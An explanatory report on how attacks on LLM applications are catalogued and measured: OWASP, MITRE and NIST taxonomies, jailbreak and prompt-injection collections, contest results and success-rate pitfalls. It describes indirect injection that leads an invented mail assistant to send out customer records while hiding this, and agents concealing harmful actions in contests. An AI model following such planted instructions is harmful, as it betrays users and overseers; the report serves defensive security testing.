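# Attack Taxonomies for Language-Model Applications, Their Mapping to Published Standards, and Collections of Attack Prompts

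## What is attacked in a language-model application, and two ways to list the attacks

An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the answer. Examples include a customer-service chat window and a program that reads a company's mail and drafts replies. The term covers the data, tools and permissions around the model as well as the model itself, because much of the damage an attacker can do depends on them.

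Organisations test these applications by attacking them. A tester can start from a collection of prompts that have made some model misbehave, or from a set of attack categories. Several bodies publish such categories. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, ranks ten risks. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what adversaries do to AI systems, and CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of flaws in software and hardware. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Categories are meant to help testers find attacks that nobody has tried yet, but it is hard to tell whether they do.

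### The parts of an application

On its own, a model takes in text and returns text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines the system under attack more broadly, to include prompts, retrieval components, memory, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators. It does so because text that does nothing in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous once the model has write access to a database.

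Before anyone uses a language-model application, its developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language that describe the model's job and how it should behave. The application typically puts this text before everything else the model receives, and users normally never see it. When a user asks a question, the application may search a store of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it lets a company change the information the assistant can use without retraining the model.

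The application then uses the model's answer. It may display the text on a web page, or turn it into a command that runs without anyone checking it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists this output handling among the common practices that open applications to attack. An agent repeats the cycle many times. The model picks a tool, such as a web search or a function that sends mail, the surrounding software calls it, and the result goes into the next prompt. One hostile sentence early on can therefore steer several later actions.

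An attacker can also start much earlier, by poisoning training data or publishing a doctored model for others to build on. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide a system's life into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. A tester who only sends text to a finished application is working in the late stages.

### One channel for instructions and data

The system prompt, the user's question, the retrieved passages and the tool results all reach the model as text in a single input. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of the security problems of LLM applications to this, and compare it with the flaw behind SQL injection. In that attack, someone types a fragment of database language into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets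 it as an instruction.

An LLM has no such slot. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this makes the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions. Developers can make an attack harder by putting markers around untrusted text or training the model to give the developer's instructions priority, but neither method creates a boundary between data and instructions. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

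He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy. If he is right that they cannot fix a language model's confusability, it makes sense to limit what the model can do when it is fooled.

This is in some tension with MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the CWE entry on badly constructed prompts, which rates cleaning user input as a highly effective remedy. The entry's example helps explain the difference, because its program expects two identifiers in a fixed format and the developer can reject anything that does not fit. A customer's letter has no fixed format, so David C's pessimism looks better founded there.

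### Injection, jailbreaks and the measurement of attacks

Prompt injection means instructions that change an application's behaviour against its developer's intent. The term dates from 2022. At first people assumed that the attacker was the user, typing into the application, a case called direct prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) pointed out that an attacker without access to the application can place instructions in content it is likely to retrieve, such as a web page. They called this indirect prompt injection and showed that it worked against Bing's chat service, code-completion engines and their own test applications. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection.

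A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its training or rules were meant to prevent. People often use the word as a synonym for prompt injection, and the two overlap, but either can occur without the other. Someone who talks a bare model, with no application or system prompt around it, into giving forbidden advice has jailbroken it without prompt injection, because there were no developer instructions to override. A customer who gets a shop's assistant to recite its system prompt has carried out an injection, but may not have obtained any harmful text. Vassilev and colleagues are not entirely consistent in their use of the term. Their glossary defines a jailbreak as something the primary user does, but elsewhere the same document lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection.

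Red teaming is structured testing, often with an adversary's methods, that looks for flaws in an AI system. Its results are usually reported as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a human or automatic judge counts as successful. The rate means little unless the judge and the set of attempts are both stated. Suppose every prompt in a set has a 12% chance of working on each try, independently of the other tries. A tester who sends each prompt once will report a rate of about 12%. A tester who sends the same prompts to the same application ten times each, and counts a prompt as successful if any try works, will report 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons between unlike quantities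 or on measurements of low validity.

### A mail assistant

From here on, this report uses the invented example of an office furniture company that gives its service desk a mail assistant. The assistant reads incoming messages, summarises them for a clerk, looks up the customer's records and drafts an answer. It may send routine answers itself.

A message arrives from an unknown address. The clerk sees a question about a late delivery and does not notice that the message also contains text meant for the assistant. The assistant processes the message, collects the records of several hundred customers and sends them to an address outside the company. It then shows the clerk an accurate summary of the delivery question.

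Nobody stole a password, and the clerk did nothing unusual. Every step used a permission the company had granted. The case is also plausible. Vassilev and colleagues describe a model in a mail client that forwards selected messages to an inbox the attacker controls.

David C passes on a rule from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger has no right to read customer records, so an assistant reading a stranger's message should not be able to read them either. The rule would have stopped the theft, but it would also keep the assistant from doing part of the job the company wanted it for, because a useful answer about a late delivery requires the order record.

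### Collections and taxonomies

A prompt collection is a list of attack prompts collected because they worked somewhere. It is not presented as covering all possible attacks. An attack taxonomy is a set of defined categories and a stated principle for sorting attacks into them.

Suppose the furniture company's tester has a collection of attack prompts that includes a message much like the one above. The tester can send it to the assistant and see whether the records leak. A leak would show that the assistant is vulnerable, but if nothing leaks, the company learns only that this wording failed on this occasion. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase endlessly, and the same reasoning applies to a fixed list of test phrases. A prompt's effect also depends on the application that receives it. A message that made another firm's assistant misuse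 a calendar tool may do nothing to an assistant without a calendar, and that failure would not be evidence of a good defence.

Unlike a collection of prompts, a taxonomy can't be sent to an assistant. Somebody has to write a test for each category first, and may write a poor one. But a category such as "instructions planted in content that the application reads" helps the tester look beyond the body of a message to attachments, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls, all of which the collection may have missed.

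One attack can fall into several of these categories. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang deliberately avoid treating attack names as mutually exclusive. In their example, a poisoned document contains instructions, hidden with unusual characters, that expose the system prompt and also trigger a tool with too many privileges. The NIST index lists prompt injection under four headings. A taxonomy may also have gaps. Vassilev and colleagues offer their terminology as a starting point and do not claim it is exhaustive.

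### Four things a taxonomy can sort

Before comparing two taxonomies, it helps to know what kind of thing their entries are. This problem is older than language models. Howard and Longstaff's *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* divides an incident into elements that include the attacker's tool, the vulnerability, the target, the unauthorized result and the attacker's objectives. A later CTOvision article with the same title observes that the elements read like one sentence, in which attackers use tools against vulnerabilities to reach some result.

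For LLM applications four units matter most, and the mail assistant supplies all of them.

| Unit | What an entry names | In the mail assistant | Where it is the main unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Something that can go wrong in the application | Customer records reach an outsider | OWASP lists |
| Technique | Something an adversary does | The sender plants instructions in a message that the assistant will read | MITRE ATLAS |
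| Weakness | A flaw in design or code | The application joins strangers' mail to the developer's instructions and lets the result trigger lookups and sending | CWE |
| Attacker's goal | What the adversary wants | To obtain data that the sender has no right to see | NIST taxonomy |

The event thus has four correct descriptions. Two testers may file it under different headings, one because data leaked and the other because someone planted instructions. They disagree only if they sort by the same unit and still reach different answers.

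A label for one unit does not determine the labels for the others. The same technique serves a different goal if the planted text gives the assistant an endless task that halts the service desk. The same risk can arise without an adversary if the assistant picks the wrong recipient for a file of customer records. That failure involves a risk and probably a weakness, but no technique or attacker's goal, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude such non-adversarial failures from their scope.

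Technique and weakness are perhaps the easiest to confuse, because people use "prompt injection" for both. MITRE uses the term for the attack, whether it exploits a badly constructed prompt or some other flaw. MITRE also advises checking the root cause before using its weakness entry, because indirect injection and jailbreaking may belong under a different weakness.

Published lists sometimes mix attacks with their results. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, the top two entries in the current OWASP list are Prompt Injection, an attacker's action, and Sensitive Information Disclosure, a result. What happened to the mail assistant would fit both categories.

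### In what sense these are standards

Vendors and testers often call all these documents "standards". Their standing differs a good deal.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes the OWASP list as community-driven guidance from a non-profit foundation, meant to help developers, data scientists and security staff decide what to deal with first. ATLAS and CWE are knowledge bases whose maintainers add and revise entries as knowledge changes. Outsiders also contribute. An employee of the security company Praetorian submitted the CWE entry on prompt construction in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November after its AI working group had commented.

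The NIST taxonomy is a government report. According to a footnote, its guidance is voluntary and creates neither a legal requirement nor a defence under any law. Yet Vassilev, the lead author, calls it "the standard" in his slides on the 2025 edition, and expects its new index to help industry build products that check compliance. The two statements are compatible if "standard" means a shared vocabulary, but a buyer could easily think "compliance" implies a legal duty.

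A formal standard is a text that a recognised standards body has adopted under its own procedures, usually as a list of requirements that a product or an organisation can meet or fail. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has one for this field, TS 104 223, which covers baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems, and David C aligns his advice with it. A formal standard is binding only when a contract or a law requires it. A law applies without anyone's agreement, and a court or regulator can enforce it. OWASP's list, ATLAS, CWE and the NIST taxonomy are neither laws nor formal standards in ETSI's sense. If a vendor advertises tests as "mapped to standards" because they are mapped to these four, the tests carry labels from voluntary documents, and a buyer cannot judge the quality of the tests from the labels alone.

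## Collections of attack prompts: where they come from and what they can show

A tester who starts from prompts can get them from several places. Chatbot users have posted jailbreaks online since late 2022, contest organisers pay entrants to write attacks, and researchers compile fixed sets for their experiments. These collections differ in what counts as an entry and in how much anyone knows about failed attempts.

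### Prompts from online communities

People began trading jailbreaks on Reddit and the chat platform Discord soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that users had shared up to December 2023, drawing on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying largely on the tags that users had given their own posts. Three labellers then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

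Most of the writers seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the busiest of these refined and posted 36 prompts over 250 days.

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues picked 55 of them and combined each with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, such as fraud, hate speech and legal advice. They put every combination to each model five times. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, answered 68.5% of the time. It also answered 41% of the time when they asked the questions without any jailbreak, so a large part of the 68.5% was not due to the jailbreaks. On political lobbying, it answered less often with the jailbreaks (89.6%) than without them (96.7%).

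JailbreakChat, one of the source websites, added nothing after May 2023, and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) noted that crowd-sourced sites had gone offline. Shen and colleagues published their dataset and planned to update it twice a year. Researchers still refer to it. For example, *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats to LLM systems, cites the study for its evidence on jailbreaks that people really use.

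### Contest entries

Forum posts rarely record failed attacks, but contest organisers can log every attempt. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. Each of its ten challenges placed the contestant's text inside a prompt for an ordinary task, such as translation. The contestant had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key, and could choose among GPT-3, ChatGPT and the open model FlanT5-XXL. Contestants solved nine challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

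The scoring rules shaped what people wrote. Shorter prompts earned more points, and a success against ChatGPT counted double. Contestants trimmed their prompts as the deadline approached and attacked ChatGPT far more than GPT-3. The organisers had expected GPT-3 to be attacked more. An attacker with other incentives might write different prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues have made the full dataset public, arguing that jailbreaks were already easy to find online and that the target phrase is harmless.

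The later contests targeted agents. In March and April 2025 Gray Swan AI, a company that runs public attack contests, invited people to attack agents built on 22 models and given simulated tools in 44 deployment scenarios. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The organisers selected 4,700 of the attacks as a benchmark. They planned to keep its leaderboard private, so that developers could not tune their models to known attacks, and to update it through further contests.

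*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second Gray Swan contest, which dealt only with indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user an answer that showed no sign of it. In one scenario, which closely resembles the furniture company's mail assistant, a user asks for urgent messages, and a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

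Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single-turn attack. This is reasonable with respect to attackers' knowledge but less convincing with respect to their skill, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

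A comparison table in the same paper lists the 2025 benchmark as not updated. Dziemian and colleagues aim to update their own benchmark quarterly, with new scenarios and the latest models each time.

### Fixed research sets

Entries in research collections are often requests rather than attacks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, which includes 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Most models refuse these instructions when given them directly. The attack is whatever extra text gets a model to comply, and researchers can test new methods on the same 500 requests that others use.

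Chao and colleagues complained that many such sets contained duplicates or behaviours that no model could carry out in text. Their set, JailbreakBench, has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. They took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from other earlier work, and wrote the remaining 55 themselves. Each harmful behaviour has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, so testers can detect a defence that refuses everything.

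JailbreakBench also has an archive of attack prompts, with the model's response to each, the verdict on it and the number of queries the attack needed. Other researchers can rerun an attack instead of rebuilding it from a description. Within two months of the first release, several groups were using parts of the benchmark, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team. JailbreakBench includes part of AdvBench, but Chao and colleagues tested AdvBench's method of judging success and found that it performed poorly.

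### What a collection does well

Contestants who want to win find attacks that the organisers did not think of. One HackAPrompt team got a model to reveal its hidden key with an input of two tokens, although the application's prompt told the model to keep the key secret. Several other teams found the same trick. A tester working from a list of categories would be very unlikely to find it. Contestants also came up with a technique that was new to Schulhoff and colleagues, who named it Context Overflow.

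Contest organizers pay little in prizes for this ingenuity. HackAPrompt's prizes came to $37,500, or about six cents per prompt. The 2025 contest paid $171,800, just under $3 per successful attack, and the 2026 contest paid about $40,000, or between $4 and $5 per successful attack. These sums exclude staff and computing costs. A tester who downloads a public collection pays only to run it.

Prompts can also be reused word for word. If the tester sends the same text to two versions of the mail assistant under the same settings, a consistent difference in the results must come from the assistant. A description such as "instructions hidden in an attachment" doesn't allow this comparison, because two people will write different attachments.

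Repeating an attack prompt is most useful after a repair. Suppose the company has found the message that was used to steal its customer records and has restricted what the assistant may look up. The tester can send that message again after every change to the model, the system prompt or the tools, to check whether the fault has come back. Programmers call this a regression test. It is useful whether or not the prompt works on other applications, because the prompt has already worked on this one.

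One run isn't enough, however. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts in their data that work only some of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. If the message succeeded on half of all tries before the repair, a single failure afterwards is weak evidence that the repair worked. Even if the repair had no effect, five failures in a row would happen about 3% of the time, assuming the tries are independent.

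### Many prompts, fewer attacks

A large collection may contain many fewer ideas than prompts. Shen and colleagues compared the wording of their 1,405 jailbreaks and found 131 clusters of similar prompts. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts, while the largest consisted of many variants of a few famous templates.

In the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies before counting, but that step misses copies that differ by even a comma. They later found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant. That single template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which is an important finding about the models. But a developer who blocked the template would turn 63 recorded successes into failures by fixing only one weakness, so a success rate calculated over prompts would exaggerate the progress.

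The obvious remedy is to keep one or two prompts from each cluster, including the less popular ones. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from outside the eleven largest clusters, and these worked 64.4% of the time on the March 2023 model, almost as often as prompts from the largest clusters. Three of them still worked more than 80% of the time in November, when most of the famous templates had stopped working.

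### Prompts that worked on some other model

A prompt enters a collection because it worked against a particular model, and it may fail against others. To measure how well attacks transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the 2026 contest and ran them against all the models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks on the more robust models also transferred best in the 2025 contest.

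A tester should therefore want attacks that have beaten a robust model, but organisers are least willing to publish those. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks, chosen because they had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. The developers received the attacks on their own models, and only the British and American government AI institutes received the full data. If the furniture company's assistant runs on one of those closed models, the 95 public attacks will fail and the tester will learn almost nothing about the assistant. Dziemian and colleagues offer to run the full benchmark for others on request.

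The caution is understandable, since a working attack on a widely used agent can be used to cause harm. But the policy gives outsiders only the weakest part of the collection, and they can't check the rest.

### Patched and trained on

Developers read the forums where jailbreaks are posted, so a collected jailbreak may soon stop working. When Shen and colleagues repeated their test on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of the main jailbreaks had dropped from 68.5% to 10.3%. Without a jailbreak, the model still answered about 42% of the time, so it had not become stricter about the questions themselves, and adding a jailbreak now made an answer less likely. The model even refused to do a simple sum when some of the old jailbreaks were placed in front of it.

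They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks. Rewording the prompts restored part of their effect, which supports this explanation and makes the improvement look much smaller. A tester who had used only the original wording in November would have recorded a fall of more than 80% in successful attacks. A regression test can be misleading in the same way. The furniture company's saved message may fail because the company removed the dangerous permission, or because a filter now blocks that message.

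Training has a similar effect. Chao and colleagues hope that developers will train models on their archived jailbreaks, which would probably make the models safer but would also spoil the archive as a test, just as publishing an exam paper spoils it for the next class. Chao and colleagues also warn that attacks developed on an undefended model give only a lower bound on how badly a defended one can fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), co-written by Schulhoff of HackAPrompt, found that defences that withstand fixed sets of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to the defence.

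### What the judge counts as a success

Attack success rates also depend on the judge, and several early judges were lenient. In AdvBench, an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the harmful behaviour, and the benchmark's automatic judge looked for matching strings of text. Chao and colleagues compared this judge with three human experts on 300 pairs of prompts and responses, including 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict 56% of the time and counted as successful 64.2% of the responses that the experts had rejected.

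Those rates imply that the experts counted 110 successes among the 300 responses and the string matcher counted 222, giving success rates of 37% and 74% for the same responses. The best of the six judges in the comparison, a Llama 3 model with a purpose-written prompt, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, and its implied count is 126.

Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing evaluation methods rated jailbreaks as significantly more effective than human judges did. Their explanation is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so it agrees to help but gives an answer of little use. A judge that checks only whether the model agreed will count this as a success. Their evaluator instead measures how much useful information the response contains.

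Judging an agent can be easier, because its actions leave a record. For the theft of customer records, the tester can check the outgoing mail. In 39 of the 41 scenarios of the 2026 contest, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call. Whether the agent had also concealed the call was less clear-cut, so a language model scored the visible answer from 0 to 10, and the answer had to score above 7 on every criterion. The organisers took this threshold from earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

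### No denominator

A list of successful attack prompts omits the failed ones, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. Contest organisers also record the failed prompts, but they still have to choose a denominator.

| Contest | Successes as a share of all tries | The other available rate |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 (Schulhoff and colleagues) | 7.7% of prompts tried out in the practice area | 83.2% of prompts entered for scoring |
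| Agent contest, 2025 (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*) | about 3.4% of attempts | 12.7% of user sessions |
| Indirect injection contest, 2026 (Dziemian and colleagues) | 3.2% of attempts | 12.8% of attempts that contestants sent for judging |

All of these figures are correct. The success rate is much higher per entry than per attempt because contestants try things out until something works and then enter it. Measured per attempt, the two contests had almost the same rate, though this comparison is shaky because the models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed. A reader who compared the 12.7% from 2025 with the 3.2% from 2026 might wrongly conclude that agents had become four times as safe in a year.

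Coverage is the share of a stated set of attack categories that the tests reach. A collection of prompts has no such set, so nobody can say what fraction of all possible jailbreaks the 1,405 from the forums represent, and collecting another thousand would not change that. Some test suites therefore label their prompts with standard categories, and a 2026 audit examined how much of the range of attacks the published benchmarks reach.

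### Sorting after collecting

Researchers can also define categories after collecting prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues documented 29 techniques by starting from those in the literature, merging duplicates and adding attacks that were new in their contest. Many of the techniques contain others. For instance, an attack that tells a model to ignore its instructions includes the simpler attack of giving it a new instruction. The team then had GPT-4 sort 1,000 of the contest prompts by technique, but its labels agreed with theirs only about 75% of the time, so the counts for each technique are rough.

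Dziemian and colleagues derived their list of attack strategies almost entirely from the submissions. A language model described the strategies in each submission, software grouped more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, and a second model and the researchers reduced these to 27 strategies. The average attempt used four of them. The strategies that worked best against agents with tools were mostly different from those that worked best against coding agents. This difference is useful for choosing tests, and it would have been hard to see in a quarter of a million unsorted attempts.

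Categories made in this way have the same limits as the contest. Schulhoff and colleagues first listed six things an attacker might want, including stealing training data and blocking a service. Their challenges tested one directly and two by proxy, and because they had the list, they could report the other three as untested. A tester who has only the prompts has no such list to check against, and could read many before noticing that every one is a direct injection, unlike the message used to rob the furniture company, which was indirect.

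## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 edition

The OWASP list gives testers a fixed set of categories to check their tests against, which the prompt collections lacked. It describes attack scenarios and countermeasures for each of its ten risks. OWASP's GenAI Security Project published the third edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, in early August 2026. A month later, the project reported more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

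The project based its earlier rankings only on practitioners' votes. For 2026 it also counted incidents. Prompt injection ranked first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

### The ten entries

The table follows the order given by SC Media, which matches the changes in rank that Help Net Security describes. The definitions condense OWASP's own and, for entries that have changed little since the 2025 edition, draw on the summary of that edition in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026). Embeddings, mentioned in the ninth entry, are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can search for similar passages.

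| 2026 entry | What it names | 2025 place | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | none |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential, personal or proprietary data gets out through an unauthorised channel | 2 | none |
| 3. Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, so a bad output can do damage | 6 | up 3 |
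| 4. Supply Chain | A model, dataset, tool or software package from outside is compromised | 3 | down 1 |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | Someone tampers with training or embedding data to change how the model behaves | 4 | down 1 |
| 6. Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use of the model disrupts the service, runs up costs or lets someone copy the model | 10 | up 4 |
| 7. Misinformation | Wrong or unsupported output looks credible enough for a person or program to act on it | 9 | up 2 |
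| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | An attacker extracts or reconstructs text that the application gives the model but does not show the user | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | down 1 |
| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the store behind retrieval or memory let someone plant or extract data | 8 | down 1 |
| 10. Improper Output Handling | The application uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | down 5 |

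Unbounded Consumption made the largest climb. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the security company Invicti wrongly says that Excessive Agency climbed the most, although the places it lists show Excessive Agency rising three and Unbounded Consumption four. ReversingLabs, another security company, swaps the sixth and seventh entries.

Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation rose, and Improper Output Handling fell. The other six entries kept the same relative order as in 2025, so the one-place drops among them are not evidence that anyone now takes those risks less seriously.

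Some entries also cover more than before. Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images or audio, and Data and Model Poisoning includes sabotage of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. Unbounded Consumption now emphasises that an attacker can spend almost nothing on a request that takes a great deal of computing to answer.

Improper Output Handling fell to last place but, according to Invicti, now also covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output. At the furniture company, if the clerk's screen loads images automatically, customer data can leak in an image's address even if the assistant has no permission to send mail. Advait Patel, who develops a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the risks above it had become more urgent, and that output handling was still unsafe.

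Hidden Context Exposure, formerly System Prompt Leakage, is the only renamed entry. The old name referred to the developer's instructions. The new one also covers retrieved policy text and the descriptions of tools the model can call, according to SecureFlag, a security training company. An attacker who learns that the mail assistant can look up many customers at once can write a more precise injection. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders will discover this material, to keep passwords and other secrets out of it, and never to rely on it alone to enforce permissions.

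### One theft, three entries

The theft of the furniture company's customer records fits Excessive Agency as well as the top two entries, because the assistant could look up several hundred customers and send mail outside the company.

The overlap matters little to readers who only want to know what practitioners worry about, but it makes incidents hard to count. If a burglar steals jewellery through an unlocked door, the incident could be counted under unlocked doors, stolen jewellery, or both. The ranking by incidents depends on how such cases are counted.

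### Combining votes and incidents

The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the records and that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counts for 75% of the final ranking and the incidents for 25%. The project leaders chose this split so that one noisy year of data would not outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

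Help Net Security, Invicti and ReversingLabs all report the weights, but none explains how the project put votes and incident counts on a common scale before combining them. The choice of scale can determine which category ranks first. Suppose there are twelve candidate categories. Category A comes first in the vote, with 95 points out of 100, but eleventh by incidents, with 5 points. Category B comes second in both, with 70 points from the vote and 60 from incidents.

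| Invented category | Vote (75%) | Incidents (25%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, by points | 95 | 5 | 72.5 |
| B, by points | 70 | 60 | 67.5 |
| A, by rank | 1 | 11 | 3.5 |
| B, by rank | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

A wins on points, where a higher total is better, but B wins on ranks, where a lower total is better. A stays ahead on points as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in incidents. Its lead is 25 points, and a third of its deficit is about 18.

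Prompt injection resembles category A. It ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower by incidents, so its average rank could be no better than 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agree on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If that entry ranked second or third in both, averaging the ranks would have put it above prompt injection. It finished below, so the project probably combined scores of some kind rather than ranks, with prompt injection coming first because it led the vote by a wide margin.

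The incidents changed the ranking most visibly for Misinformation. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, calls Excessive Agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. His comment appears in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, among remarks from the project's sponsors and supporters, and Zenity sells protection against that risk.

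The ranking by incidents also depends on the mix of the two sources. A vulnerability database mostly records flaws in software products, and a chatbot's wrong answer is rarely one of those, so the high count for Misinformation probably comes mainly from the AI-harm database.

For the 2017 edition of its older Top 10 for web applications, OWASP collected results from 23 contributors covering about 114,000 applications and published the raw data, according to its *Top 10 2017 Methodology and Data*. Part of that data recorded how many applications had each flaw at least once, so OWASP could estimate how common a flaw was among the applications tested. The 2026 incidents don't allow such an estimate, because nobody knows how many LLM applications were running or how many attacks on them failed.

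### Why prompt injection is rare in the records

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the project leaders' explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences work.

A low count does not necessarily mean a low risk. An article in Communications of the ACM warns against judging a project's security by how many vulnerabilities it has fixed, because finding them takes effort, new tools can make some kinds easier to find, and engineers are not always candid about their mistakes. But this reasoning also counts against Invicti, because if the count depends on how hard people look and what they report, a low count does not prove that defences are good either.

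The idea that defences are keeping incidents down also fits poorly with the project's other statements. Its leaders open the 2026 edition by telling developers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", because the model will be fooled. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. In the 2026 contest on indirect injection, some attacks worked against every model. If defences are keeping incidents down, they must mostly be limits around the model, which stop a successful injection from doing damage. This is possible, but the incident count is not enough to confirm it.

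Sensitive Information Disclosure ranks high in the incident record, which is also hard to reconcile with a defence effect. Companies were protecting confidential data long before they had language models, so such an effect should have lowered that count too.

The way incidents are labeled could also explain both rankings. An incident report often begins with what went wrong, such as a leaked file or a command that should not have run. If each record gets only one label, and that label describes the damage, an injection that causes a leak is counted as disclosure. Prompt injection would then look rare even if attackers used it often.

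Shifat and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They collected 295 security advisories that mentioned LLM components, published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. They then drew 100 at random from the 260 that affected software connected or possibly connected with LLMs. Two people labeled each advisory using the 2025 OWASP list, and they gave 37 advisories more than one label. Prompt Injection applied to 18 advisories and was the third most common label, after Supply Chain (44) and Excessive Agency (20).

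The advisories' data fields would not have shown this. They list the affected package, its versions, the severity and the type of coding flaw, but not whether a language model played any part. One advisory, for the text-processing package spacy-llm, which uses language models, is correctly labelled "code injection", but the label does not show that the attack works through prompt templates and text the model generates.

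If OWASP gave each incident one label and ranked the categories by count, at least ten categories had more incidents than prompt injection, which therefore had at most one eleventh of OWASP's 6,639 records (603, or about 9%). A random sample with 18 cases in 100 suggests a true share between about 12% and 27%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Using several labels may explain part of it, and so may the choice of records. GitHub's database covers open-source packages, which helps explain why Supply Chain had such a large lead, and it contains nothing like the AI-harm records in OWASP's set.

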